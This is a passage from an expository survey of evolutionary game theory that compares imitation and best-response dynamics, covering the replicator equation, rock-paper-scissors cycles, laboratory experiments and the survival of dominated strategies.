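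If agents know the payoff distributions and the population state, Schlag notes, the best rule by the same standard is best response. Which of the two rules is best therefore depends on how much agents know. *Which one should I imitate?* (Schlag 1996) covers an intermediate case, in which each agent sees two others, and shows that no rule is best in every bandit. Copying the highest payoff in view (imitate-the-best) isn't improving there either. If A always pays 2 and B pays 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, these imitators drift toward A although B pays 2.5 on average.

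A game also differs from a bandit because payoffs change as others switch. Schlag extends the result to two populations that play against each other, but judges a rule by how well it does while the opposing population stays the same. This makes the imitator as myopic as the best responder. Within a single population, average payoffs are not even guaranteed to rise. In Weibull's example, the prisoner's dilemma, each imitator who switches to defection gains, but the population's average payoff falls.

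The lesson about payoff sizes carries over to games. Suppose the safe choice in a stag hunt pays 3, and the risky one pays 10 if the partner also takes the risk and nothing otherwise. The risky choice pays more on average once more than 30% of the population make it, and above that threshold both best responders and proportional imitators move toward it. Loginov shows that agents who copy anyone they happen to see earning more move toward it only above 50%. At 40%, most risk-takers have just earned nothing, so they switch if they see a neighbour earning the safe 3. This natural form of copying can therefore move a population in the opposite direction from best response even with two strategies, which the replicator dynamic cannot do.

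### Playing against an imitator

A simple rule might do well against other simple rules and still be easy to exploit for someone who works out how it operates. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) examined this possibility in *Unbeatable Imitation*, after an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against computers running various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that used imitate-the-best.

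With two players, an imitator following this rule copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more, and otherwise repeats its own. Duersch and colleagues match the imitator with the most dangerous opponent they can define. This opponent knows the imitator's rule and starting action, has unlimited patience and foresight, and tries to maximise the sum of all future differences between its payoff and the imitator's.

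Their introductory example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Both earn 3 if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. An opponent who goes straight wins that round by 3 points, but the imitator then goes straight in every later round, so the opponent can never win another. An opponent who cares only about their own total does best to always swerve, and both then earn 3 per round.

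A myopic best responder does much worse against the same opponent. The best reply to going straight is to swerve, so against an opponent who always goes straight, the best responder earns 1 in every round while the opponent earns 4. The gap between their total payoffs grows without limit.

The argument extends to every symmetric game with two actions. When the two actions meet, at most one can earn more than the other, so the opponent can win at most one round before the imitator adopts the winning action. With more actions, the imitator copies each winning action, so an opponent who wants to keep winning must always find another action that beats it. In a finite game, this can go on forever only if some of the actions form a cycle, with each losing to the next. Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit an imitator without limit if and only if the game contains a set of actions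 each of which loses to another action in the set. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard case, an opponent facing an imitator who starts with rock plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and wins every time.

Many games that economists study contain no such circle. In linear Cournot duopoly, public goods games and minimum-effort coordination games, the imitator's total loss relative to the opponent never exceeds the largest possible loss in a single round. This is because the difference between the players' payoffs is the sum of a part that depends only on the first player's action and a part that depends only on the second's. For Cournot duopoly with more general demand and single-peaked profits, contests in which players bid for a prize, and a standard bargaining game, Duersch and colleagues prove the weaker result that the total loss is finite.

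These guarantees concern only the gap between the two players' payoffs. Whether imitation or best response earns more depends on the opponent's goal. In chicken, if the opponent always goes straight, an imitator gets nothing in every round after the first, while a best responder would get 1. If the opponent maximises their own payoff, the imitator gets 3, which is more than a best responder would get.

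The guarantees can also fail after small changes to the imitation rule or the number of players. If the imitator copied after ties as well, an opponent in a price war could repeatedly lure it into raising its price and then undercut it. With three firms, two can conspire to exploit an imitator. In an example from the paper, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. In one period the two conspirators produce 22.5 units each and the imitator produces nothing. In the next period the imitator copies them by producing 22.5, while one conspirator produces 68, which pushes the price below cost, and the other produces nothing. Producing nothing is then the most successful action, so the imitator copies that, and the conspirators go back to sharing a monopoly profit. The scheme takes coordination and foresight, and Duersch and colleagues leave open whether real people would manage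 it.

### Strategies that nobody uses

Imitation can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared, so a population can get stuck at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, such as universal cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This is the most serious objection to imitation, and it looks like a basic failure to anyone who wants evolution to explain why people play Nash equilibria.

Defenders of imitation reply that such states can persist only if the strategies that would pay more are entirely unused. Suppose that a population starts with every strategy in use and that its path under the replicator dynamic converges to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. At that state, some strategy b pays more than the average by some amount g. Payoffs change continuously with the shares, so once the population is close enough to the state, b pays at least g/2 more than the average. From then on, b's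 share grows at a proportional rate of at least g/2, so it would eventually exceed one. This is impossible, so the path can't converge to that state.

John Nachbar proved this for the replicator dynamic in 1990, and Weibull extended it to any dynamic under which, whenever some strategies earn above-average payoffs, at least one of them grows. Immanuel Bomze had shown in 1986 that rest points of the replicator dynamic that are not Nash equilibria are unstable. Weibull connects these results with the "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium in John Nash's doctoral thesis. Nash imagined large populations whose members know little about the game but learn from experience how well different strategies do. If such a population's behaviour settles down, its members act as if they had all correctly anticipated a Nash equilibrium.

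The reply is weaker for real populations than for the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share can become tiny but never reaches zero. In a population of a thousand, a share of one in a million means that nobody uses the strategy, so there is nobody left to copy. The theorem also doesn't cover populations that never settle down.

Sandholm's hybrid rules are a more robust answer. Agents usually consider the strategy of someone they meet, but occasionally consider one picked at random from the full list, and they switch only if the new strategy has a higher payoff. With any positive weight on random picks, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

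When agents switch both by copying others and by trying strategies picked at random, the population is at rest exactly at the Nash equilibria. Its motion is aV + bW, where V is the motion from copying, W is the motion from random picks, and a and b are positive weights. Both kinds of switching move agents toward higher payoffs, so Σᵢ πᵢVᵢ and Σᵢ πᵢWᵢ are never negative, where πᵢ is the payoff to strategy i. If the state is not a Nash equilibrium, someone could gain by switching, and random picks will sometimes find the better strategy, so the second sum is positive. The weighted total is then positive too, but it would be zero if the population were at rest. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody switches for either reason.

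Random picks do bring back the problem of finding out an untried strategy's payoff, but very few are needed, because a better strategy can spread by copying once a few agents use it. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma the payoff from defection is always 1 higher than from cooperation, that agents switch at a rate equal to the payoff difference, and that 1% of their candidate strategies are picked at random from the two available. A population that starts with no defectors reaches 50% defection after about 5.3 units of time, or about 9.9 units if only one candidate in ten thousand is a random pick.

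## The case that the choice of rule seldom matters

A modeller may not need to know whether people copy others or calculate a best response, because both rules move a population toward strategies that currently earn high payoffs, and in large classes of games that is enough to determine where the population ends up. Golman and Page summarise the support for this view before arguing against it. Hopkins showed in 1999 that best response and the replicator dynamic usually have the same long-run properties. Feltovich found that models in which people form beliefs about others produce similar patterns of behaviour to models in which they repeat whatever has worked. Salmon's review of earlier experiments found only subtle differences between learning rules.

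### Equilibria that attract under both rules

At a strict equilibrium where everyone plays b, every other strategy earns less by some margin. Payoffs change continuously with the shares, so b is still the only best reply when nearly everyone plays it. Best responders then all switch to b, and under the replicator dynamic its share grows because it earns more than the average. In the coordination game whose strategies earn x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃, strategy 1 is the worst of the three conventions, yet the population returns to it under both rules from shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, where it earns 0.9 and the others earn 0.1 and 0.15. The same would happen under almost any rule that favours strategies with higher payoffs.

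A population can also settle on a mixture. In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable state as a Nash equilibrium that no small group of deviants can invade. Write y·Ax for the average payoff of agents who play the mixture y in a population at state x. Then x is evolutionarily stable if no y earns more against x than x itself does, and if every other y that earns just as much against x satisfies

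x·Ay > y·Ay.

The earlier hawk-dove game has such a state at 50% hawks, where both strategies earn the same, so every mixture does equally well. If the share of hawks is y, hawks earn 2 − 3y and doves earn 1 − y. An even mixture earns more than the population average by 2(1/2 − y)², a difference that is positive unless y is one half.

Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, uses a slightly stronger version of this condition, which requires unused strategies to earn strictly less than those in use. He proves that a state meeting it is locally stable under best response and under broad classes of other rules. Earlier work had proved the same for imitative dynamics, so a modeller can check the condition without choosing a rule.

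If an evolutionarily stable state x* uses every strategy, it attracts from everywhere and not just from nearby. Hofbauer and Sandholm show why. All strategies earn the same at x*, so (x* − y)·Ax* = 0 for any other state y. Evolutionary stability gives (x* − y)·Ay > 0, and subtracting one from the other leaves

(x* − y)·A(x* − y) < 0.

This is the condition for a stable game with a strict inequality, and best responders converge to equilibrium in every stable game. Under the replicator dynamic, the quantity Σᵢ xᵢ* log xᵢ, which is largest at x = x*, changes at the rate Σᵢ xᵢ*(πᵢ − π̄). This rate is how much more the mixture x* would earn than the current population, and it is positive everywhere except at x*. A population that starts with every strategy in use therefore converges to x*.

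A similar result holds in potential games, such as the one commuters play when they choose between congested roads. Imitators increase the potential function, as best responders do. Under imitation, it rises at the rate Σᵢ xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)², the variance of payoffs in the population, which is zero only when all strategies in use have the same payoff.

Theorists, including Hofbauer and Sandholm, have established convergence in stable games for six basic dynamics. The result for the replicator dynamic is weaker when the inequality is not strict, because the population may then circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that the inequality is never strict when agents interact only with members of other populations, as when buyers meet only sellers. Stable games in those settings are therefore always borderline cases, like matching pennies.

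### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors covers the borderline case and the cases on either side of it. A win gives a payoff of w, a loss gives −l and a tie gives 0, where w and l are positive. The only Nash equilibrium is the centre, where one third of the population plays each strategy. If w is larger than l, the centre is evolutionarily stable and both rules lead to it.

Now set w = l = 1 and start with 60% of the population playing rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors.

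| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Payoff | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Rate of change, replicator | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Rate of change, best response | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Paper is the best reply, so every best responder with a chance to revise switches to it. Imitators come across six rock players for every paper player, and rock also has an above-average payoff, so rock grows four times as fast as paper.

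To see where the replicator path goes, multiply the three shares together. The product grows at the proportional rate

(w − l)(1 − 3q),

where q = x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R, and q is below one third everywhere except at the centre. When w = l the product never changes. From the state in the table it stays at 0.018, and each strategy's share swings between about 9% and 67% forever.

In rock-paper-scissors, best responders converge to the centre, as they converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) note in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* that the best available payoff falls as e⁻ᵗ, and this payoff is zero only at the centre.

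This difference is compatible with the view that the rule seldom matters, because it arises only when w = l exactly, and a slight change in payoffs removes it. For all other values of w and l, the centre is stable under both rules or under neither. When w is smaller than l, play moves away from the centre under both rules, but to different places.

Under the replicator dynamic the product of the shares now falls toward zero, and the population spirals out toward the edge of the triangle. It comes close to all-rock, then all-paper, then all-scissors, and stays longer near each corner than near the one before. A population of best responders instead approaches a fixed cycle, the Shapley triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, named such cycles after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 found the first game in which fictitious play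 does not settle down.

With w = 1 and l = 2, one corner of the Shapley triangle has shares of 2/7 for rock, 4/7 for paper and 1/7 for scissors. Best responders switch to paper until they reach this corner, where scissors earns as much as paper, and then they switch to scissors. After 0.69 units of time, the shares of rock and paper have halved, rock earns as much as scissors, and they begin to switch to rock. Imitators at the first corner overshoot the turn and keep moving mainly toward paper, because its larger share makes it grow at a rate of 0.163 while scissors grows at only 0.041.

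In general, the shares at each corner of the Shapley triangle are in the proportions w² : wl : l². If w is only slightly smaller than l, the triangle is small. With w = 0.9 and l = 1, no share on it goes above 37% or below 29%. The replicator path still goes all the way to the edge, although it takes longer.

### What happens to the averages

Hofbauer and Sigmund (1998) show in their textbook chapter *Other game dynamics* that no reasonable dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, so cycling as such is not specific to either rule. Related cycles under the two rules would support the third view. In three games, including rock-paper-scissors, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer found that the replicator population's average state over time approached the same polygon that best responders follow.

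Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, explain most of this pattern with one theorem. Let X be the average of the population state from the start until time t. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio between two strategies' shares grows at a percentage rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. Adding up these changes over time gives

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) exp(t πᵢ(X)) / Σⱼ xⱼ(0) exp(t πⱼ(X)).

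Here t πᵢ(X) is the total payoff that strategy i has accumulated. Payoffs under random pairing are linear in the shares, so a strategy's average payoff over time equals its payoff against the average state.

This is the logit formula with a noise level of 1/t, apart from the starting shares, whose influence fades. Suppose two strategies start with equal shares and one earns 0.1 more than the other on average. It is 2.7 times as common at time 10 and 22,000 times as common at time 100. A population of imitators thus comes to play almost exactly a best reply to its own history, even though none of them remembers anything.

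The time average X moves toward the current state x at the rate (x − X)/t. Since x is nearly a best reply to X, the average follows fictitious play, which is the best-response dynamic on a logarithmic time scale, with an error that shrinks to zero. Hofbauer and colleagues conclude that the average ends up in a set where best-response paths can remain forever and where such paths, if arbitrarily small jumps are allowed, can lead from any point to any other. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends the link between time averages and best response to a wider family of reinforcement-learning rules.

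This is enough to support the third view for zero-sum games. In matching pennies and standard rock-paper-scissors, imitators cycle forever, but their average play converges to the same equilibrium that best responders reach. The theorem also implies that if the average converges to a single state in a two-player game, that state is a Nash equilibrium. A counterexample shows that this can fail with three players.

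| Rock-paper-scissors | Replicator path | Average of the replicator path | Best-response path |
|---|---|---|---|
| w > l | centre | centre | centre |
| w = l | circles the centre | centre | centre |
| w < l | edge of the state space | Shapley triangle | Shapley triangle |

The theorem alone does not establish the last row. When w is smaller than l, it allows the average to converge to either the centre or the Shapley triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer use a more direct argument to show that the average usually converges to the triangle. The average also moves more and more slowly. With w = 1 and l = 2, each lap of the triangle eventually takes eight times as long as the one before.

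Agreement between averages is not much help to someone who cares about the population's state on a given day. Nearly everyone may be playing scissors at a moment when the average is halfway along a side of the triangle. Cycling can also have lasting effects, such as keeping a dominated strategy in use under some rules.

The theorem has a more basic limit in games with several strict equilibria. Each equilibrium is a set of the kind the theorem describes, since best responders who start there stay there. The theorem therefore holds whichever equilibrium the imitators reach. It does not imply that best responders who start from the same state as the imitators reach the same equilibrium.

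### Cycles in the laboratory

For a long time, experiments found little evidence that play in real groups cycles. Hoffman and colleagues had groups of eight people play rock-paper-scissors for 100 periods, with a payoff of −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. They reported average play close to equilibrium and no evidence of cycles, although play was farther from equilibrium when the payoff for a win was 0.1.

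Average play can be misleading. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, calculate the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP). In one of their games, the first strategy's share swings between 8% and 60% as best responders go around the cycle. Its average share is 29%, close to its 28% share in the Nash equilibrium, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the group had reached equilibrium. Something similar happened in research on price competition, where data that had seemed to match a mixed equilibrium showed clear price cycles when reanalyzed.

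*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) describes an experiment designed to detect cycles. In three-minute periods, each student in a group of eight played against the average choice of the others. Students clicked on a triangle to choose any mixture of the three strategies, and colours on the triangle showed what each mixture would currently earn. In the "slow" treatment, a student's mixture moved toward the point clicked at a speed that took it from one corner to another in ten seconds. In the "instant" treatment, it moved at once. Two further treatments divided the period into 20 rounds of simultaneous choices, with any mixture allowed in one treatment and only single strategies in the other.

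Cason and colleagues used three payoff tables with the same Nash equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In the stable game, a win adds more to the payoff from a tie than a loss subtracts. In the two unstable games, a loss subtracts more than a win adds, and the second unstable game also reverses which strategy beats which. They ran eleven sessions and obtained six independent observations of each combination of game and treatment they tested.

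In the slow treatment, the groups cycled around the equilibrium about eight times per period in both unstable games. They almost always moved in the predicted direction, which was counterclockwise in one game and clockwise in the other. This is good evidence for evolutionary models over a static equilibrium, but both rules predict these directions.

The rules do predict cycles of different sizes. Cason and colleagues measured size by the average squared distance from equilibrium, which is 0.187 on the Shapley triangle. A population that spent nearly all its time near the corners of the state space, as the replicator dynamic predicts in the long run, would have a value of at least 0.375. In the unstable games the groups averaged between 0.044 and 0.129, depending on the treatment. The cycles also shrank between the first and last periods in 22 of the 24 blocks of continuous play, whereas the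 replicator dynamic predicts that they grow in the unstable games. Cason and colleagues conclude that best response with errors fits the data better.

The test favoured best response, however. The coloured triangle did the best responder's calculations for the students, who saw the population's average choice and payoff but not what any other individual did or earned, so they could hardly have imitated successful individuals. The speed of the replicator's outward spiral also depends on the scale of payoffs, so three minutes might be too short for it to reach the edge. The experiment shows that people with this information respond roughly as best responders do, but it doesn't show what they would do with less information.

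Average play in the unstable games was closer to the TASP than to the Nash equilibrium. Statistical tests rejected the Nash shares in all five unstable treatments and the TASP shares in two. Average payoffs ranged from 48.8 to 50.7, between the 48 expected at equilibrium and the 51.1 expected on the Shapley triangle.

In the stable game, where both rules predict convergence, the cycles became smaller but did not die out. Bednarik and Hofbauer's explanation is that if a small fraction of the population revises at the same moment, even exact best responders overshoot, and the centre repels them. In standard rock-paper-scissors with about 5% revising at each step, paper's share can reach 44% by the time rock has fallen to one third. With 1% revising, it can still reach 39%, because the width of the swings shrinks with the square root of the step size. The step size, which the smooth equations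 leave out, can therefore matter as much as the choice between the rules.

Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game when choices were simultaneous. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this. It corrects two mistakes in how they counted cycles and reports significant cycles in all the discrete treatments.

### Stability and the size of a basin

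In a game with one equilibrium that attracts from everywhere, the choice of rule affects only the path and the speed. With several stable equilibria, the rules may still lead to the same equilibrium from every starting point, as they do in the coordination game with payoffs x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃. Under the replicator dynamic, if strategy 3 has a higher payoff than strategy 2, then x₃ grows relative to x₂, which increases strategy 3's lead. The same is true of every pair, so the strategy with the highest payoff at the start always wins. Best responders adopt that strategy at once and never leave it, so the basins of attraction are identical. The paths can still differ, since strategy 2 can grow under imitation while it shrinks under best response.

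Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, gives general conditions for this kind of agreement. The basins coincide if neither dynamic crosses the lines on which two strategies have equal payoffs. This condition holds in the coordination game because the ratio of the two strategies' shares is constant along each such line. Castro also proves a weaker result for games with an unstable equilibrium that mixes all strategies. Under a condition on the directions in which the replicator dynamic leaves that equilibrium, a stable pure equilibrium's basins under the two dynamics overlap in a region of positive size. Castro's examples suggest that the overlap is often large.

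But the basin of a stable equilibrium, though it has positive size, can be very small. In the stag hunt where only starts with more than 99% stag hunters lead to all-stag, the all-stag basin is tiny. An equilibrium that is stable under both rules could therefore have a basin that covers most of the state space under one rule and very little of it under the other. Golman and Page construct three-strategy games with two strict equilibria, both stable under both rules, in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point.

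## Whether dominated strategies disappear

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy has a higher payoff at every population state. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Players can avoid dominated strategies without predicting what others will do, and Viossat (2011) calls avoiding them perhaps the most basic of the rationality concepts that evolution might support. Best response and the replicator dynamic both eventually eliminate strictly dominated strategies, and the proofs are short.

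Suppose strategy i dominates strategy j by at least d at every state. Under best response, j is never the best reply, so nobody switches to it and everybody who plays it leaves at the first opportunity. Its share follows ẋⱼ = −xⱼ and falls as e⁻ᵗ, halving every 0.69 units of time regardless of the size of d.

Under the replicator dynamic, each strategy's percentage growth rate is its payoff minus the average. The average cancels when one compares i and j:

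d/dt log(xⱼ/xᵢ) = (πⱼ − π̄) − (πᵢ − π̄) = πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ −d.

The ratio xⱼ/xᵢ therefore falls at least as fast as e⁻ᵈᵗ. If some agents played i at the start, xⱼ goes to zero, because xᵢ can't exceed one. With d = 0.1, the ratio halves in at most 6.9 units of time. Before it vanishes, a dominated strategy can influence which equilibrium the population reaches.

Ethan Akin proved the replicator result in 1980, and Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang later extended it to every dynamic in which strategies' percentage growth rates have the same order as their payoffs. This property doesn't guarantee that j disappears if only a mixture of strategies dominates it. Hofbauer and Weibull identify a sufficient and essentially necessary condition, convex monotonicity, in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (1996). It requires that whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the average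 growth rate of the mixture's strategies, weighted by their shares, is higher than the pure strategy's growth rate. The replicator dynamic meets this condition because its growth rates are linear in payoffs.

The proof also assumes that growth follows expected payoffs. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study an agent who plans against an imagined opponent and weights each payoff by the logarithm of the opponent's probability instead of the probability. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so larger payoffs produce lower scores. An action with payoffs of 2 and 1 scores −2.08 against an even mixture, while one with payoffs of 1 and 0 scores −0.69, so the same replicator equation eliminates the dominant action.

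### A slightly worse twin

The two proofs work for different reasons. Under best response, no players switch to a dominated strategy. Under the replicator dynamic, some do, but two strategies with equal payoffs keep a constant ratio, so nothing offsets even a tiny disadvantage as it accumulates. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, show that a small change to either rule can be enough to let dominated strategies survive.

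They start with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2, so that play keeps cycling. They then add a fourth strategy, the twin, which is identical to scissors in every match. Suppose that agents use pairwise comparison: they pick a candidate from the full list of strategies and switch at a rate equal to its payoff advantage, if it has one. Scissors and its twin then attract equal numbers of newcomers, and each loses the same fraction of its current players. If R is the rate at which a scissors player leaves,

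ẋ_S − ẋ_T = −R(x_S − x_T).

The difference between the twins' shares shrinks whenever R is positive, which happens repeatedly because the population keeps cycling. In the long run, the twins become equally common.

Subtracting d from the twin's payoff makes scissors strictly dominate it. If d is small, the population's motion changes only slightly. The pull toward equal shares remains and offsets the twin's lower payoff. The table compares the rules at one moment in the cycle, with d = 0.3, 20% of the population playing rock and 60% playing paper.

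| | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Payoff | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Growth relative to share, best response | 5.67 | −1 |
| Growth relative to share, replicator | 0.495 | 0.195 |
| Growth relative to share, pairwise comparison | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Under pairwise comparison, the twin gains fewer new players than scissors does, but it has so few players that its percentage growth is higher. Dissatisfied rock and paper players who happen to consider the twin find that it does better than their current strategy, and they don't check whether scissors would do better still.

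Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if the twin's disadvantage d is small enough, its share rises above one sixth again and again forever, from most starting points. In simulations with larger d, the twin under pairwise comparison keeps returning to at least 10% of the population for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for d up to 0.66, which is large compared with a gain of 1 for winning. These limits fall to 0.14 and 0.22 if agents instead compare the candidate's payoff with the population average. For example, a rock player earning −1 will accept a mediocre strategy when comparing it with their own payoff, but not when comparing it with the average.

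Their main theorem covers every dynamic that meets four conditions:

- The motion changes continuously with payoffs and the population state.
- Growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused strategy that is a best reply at a state that isn't a Nash equilibrium gains players.

For each such dynamic, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. To prove this for all of them at once, Hofbauer and Sandholm build a game whose payoffs push the population away from the centre when it is close and back toward the centre when it is far away. Under any dynamic with positive correlation, the population ends up circling in a ring between these two regions. A slightly worse copy of one strategy survives there.

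Best response is exempt from the theorem only because it is discontinuous. Logit choice, its smoothed version, never eliminates any strategy, since each always has some chance of being chosen, and a dominated strategy's share can be far from negligible. With noise η, revising agents choose the twin e^(−d/η) times as often as scissors at every state, so its share settles at that multiple of the share of scissors. With η = 0.1, the multiple is 0.61 for d = 0.05 and 0.007 for d = 0.5. When η is very small and d is much smaller still, the twin's share peaks at close to 2/7 in each cycle.

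Imitation escapes this result because it never introduces unused strategies, but hybrid rules that add occasional random picks to imitation satisfy all four conditions. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine nine parts replicator dynamic with one part pairwise comparison in a game where a win has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of −1.1, and a slightly worse copy of another strategy survives. Adding random picks therefore stops a population from getting stuck at a state that isn't a Nash equilibrium, but it also removes the guarantee that the population will abandon dominated strategies.

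Under these four conditions, a dominated strategy can survive only if the population never settles down, because any state it settles at is a Nash equilibrium. In potential games, for instance, pairwise comparison leads to equilibrium, so dominated strategies die out. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that people will stop using a strategy once they notice it is dominated, but argue that noticing requires comparing two strategies' payoffs at every state, which is a lot to expect in a large and complicated game. People are also most likely to rely on simple rules in such games.

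### Copying that favours rare or common strategies

*The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* gives the usual summary of this literature, which is that in continuous time, imitative dynamics always eliminate strictly dominated strategies, but dynamics that can introduce unused strategies need not. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) argue in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that this contrast depends on a narrow definition of imitation. In the standard protocols, an agent meets one random person, so it considers each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share. Small, quite natural changes to this step favour either rare or common strategies.

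For example, suppose that a revising agent who meets someone playing its own strategy tries once more. An agent playing i meets a player of another strategy j at the first attempt with probability xⱼ, and at the second with probability xᵢxⱼ, so it considers j with probability xⱼ(1 + xᵢ). It then adopts j with probability proportional to j's payoff, as in imitation of success. The second attempt multiplies the agent's chance of considering a change by 1 + xᵢ. This factor is larger for players of common strategies, so the protocol favours rare ones.

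Let strategy 1 always pay u₁ and strategy 2 always pay a smaller positive amount u₂. The flow from 1 to 2 is x₁x₂(1 + x₁)u₂, and the flow back is x₂x₁(1 + x₂)u₁. They balance when

u₂/u₁ = (1 + x₂)/(1 + x₁).

Strategy 2 settles at 20% of the population if its payoff is two thirds of strategy 1's, and at one third of the population if its payoff is four fifths. It disappears only if its payoff is half of strategy 1's or less. With up to m attempts, it survives whenever its payoff is more than 1/m of strategy 1's.

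These thresholds depend on where payoffs are measured from. When two strategies have payoffs of 1 and 2, they are at the threshold where the inferior one dies out. When 8 is added to both payoffs, its share settles at 42%, because agents who respond only to the other person's payoff barely distinguish 9 from 10. In the standard version of imitation of success, such a constant cancels out.

Protocols that favour common strategies can have more extreme results. Suppose that an agent meets three people, considers whichever strategy most of them use, and again adopts it with probability proportional to its payoff. If there are two strategies and one pays 20% less than the other, the inferior one takes over the whole population when its initial share is above about 61%. If it pays half as much, it still takes over when its initial share is above about 78%.

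In these examples, agents sometimes switch to a strategy with a lower payoff than their own. If they never do so, a dominated strategy can't survive in a game with only two strategies, because nobody would switch to it. With more strategies, players of a third one may still gain by switching to the dominated strategy, as rock players do with the twin. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that in cycling games like Hofbauer and Sandholm's, copying that favours rare strategies can keep a dominated strategy at close to half the population, and copying that favours common ones can keep it close to 100%. The proof relies on the dominated strategy having only a very small payoff disadvantage.

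The cycle can also come from outside the population. In one simulation, an opponent alternates between two actions. Strategy 1 has a payoff of 1 against the first action and 0 against the second, strategy 2 has the reverse, and strategy 3 always has a slightly lower payoff than strategy 2. Agents make up to four attempts to find someone using a different strategy, and copy that strategy only if its payoff is higher. Strategy 3 averages about 20% of the population when its payoff is 0.05 below strategy 2's, and about 10% when the gap is 0.1.

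### Judging a strategy by a few matches

An agent's actual payoff often depends on whom it happens to meet, so the agent may mistake a lucky match for a good strategy. Loginov's imitators, who copy anyone they see earning more, can make this mistake and move toward the strategy with the lower average payoff. This violates the condition behind the general elimination result for imitation, but Loginov proves that they still eliminate any strategy that another pure strategy dominates.

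The proof compares a player of the dominating strategy i with a player of the dominated strategy j when both have met the same kind of opponent. The i-player has earned more, so anyone who would copy the j-player would also copy the i-player, and any payoff that would make the i-player switch would make the j-player switch too. Players of both strategies are equally likely to meet each kind of opponent, so i always has the higher percentage growth rate.

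This argument fails if a strategy is dominated only by a mixture of other strategies. In one of Loginov's games, strategy 1 gets 4 against strategy 3 and 1 otherwise, strategy 3 gets 1 against itself and 4 otherwise, and strategy 2 always gets the same payoff, somewhere between 1 and 4. An even mixture of strategies 1 and 3 averages 2.5 against any opponent, so it dominates strategy 2 if strategy 2 gets less than that. Half the population ends up playing strategy 3, so strategies 1 and 3 each get 4 half the time and 1 half the time. When a strategy 2 player meets a player of strategy 1 or 3, the strategy 2 player therefore switches half the time, and the other player would switch to strategy 2 just as often. As a result, strategy 2 survives even if its payoff is only 1.1, whereas the replicator dynamic would eliminate it.

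Agents can also test strategies themselves. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998) introduced agents who try each action once and keep the one with the best result. Sethi's *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* showed that a stable equilibrium of this process can include strictly dominated actions. Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo's *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2019) generalised the process to any number of trials, each against a new random opponent.

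In one example, two players each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units of effort. Each unit takes 4 from its contributor's payoff and adds 3 to both players' payoffs, so contributing nothing is dominant. But an agent might try contributing 2 with a partner who also contributes 2, and earn 4, then try contributing nothing with a partner who does the same, and earn 0, so it will contribute. When everyone tries each level once, the population can rest at about 52% contributing nothing, 28% contributing one unit and 20% contributing two. When everyone tries each level four times, the state where everyone contributes nothing is stable again.

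More trials don't always hurt a dominated strategy. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) analyses a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l. If agents try each action once, cooperation does better only when the agent meets a cooperator while trying cooperation and a defector while trying defection. With a share x of cooperators, this has probability x(1 − x), so ẋ = x(1 − x) − x = −x², and cooperation dies out.

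With two trials of each action and with g and l below 1, cooperation looks better whenever the agent meets more cooperators while cooperating than while defecting. When the share of cooperators, x, is small, this happens with probability of about 2x, which is more than x, so cooperation spreads until it settles at about 28%. With k ≥ 2 trials of each action, cooperation persists at between 28% and 50% if g and l are both below 1/(k − 1). That condition becomes very restrictive as k grows, and in any given game everyone ends up playing the dominant strategy if there are enough trials.

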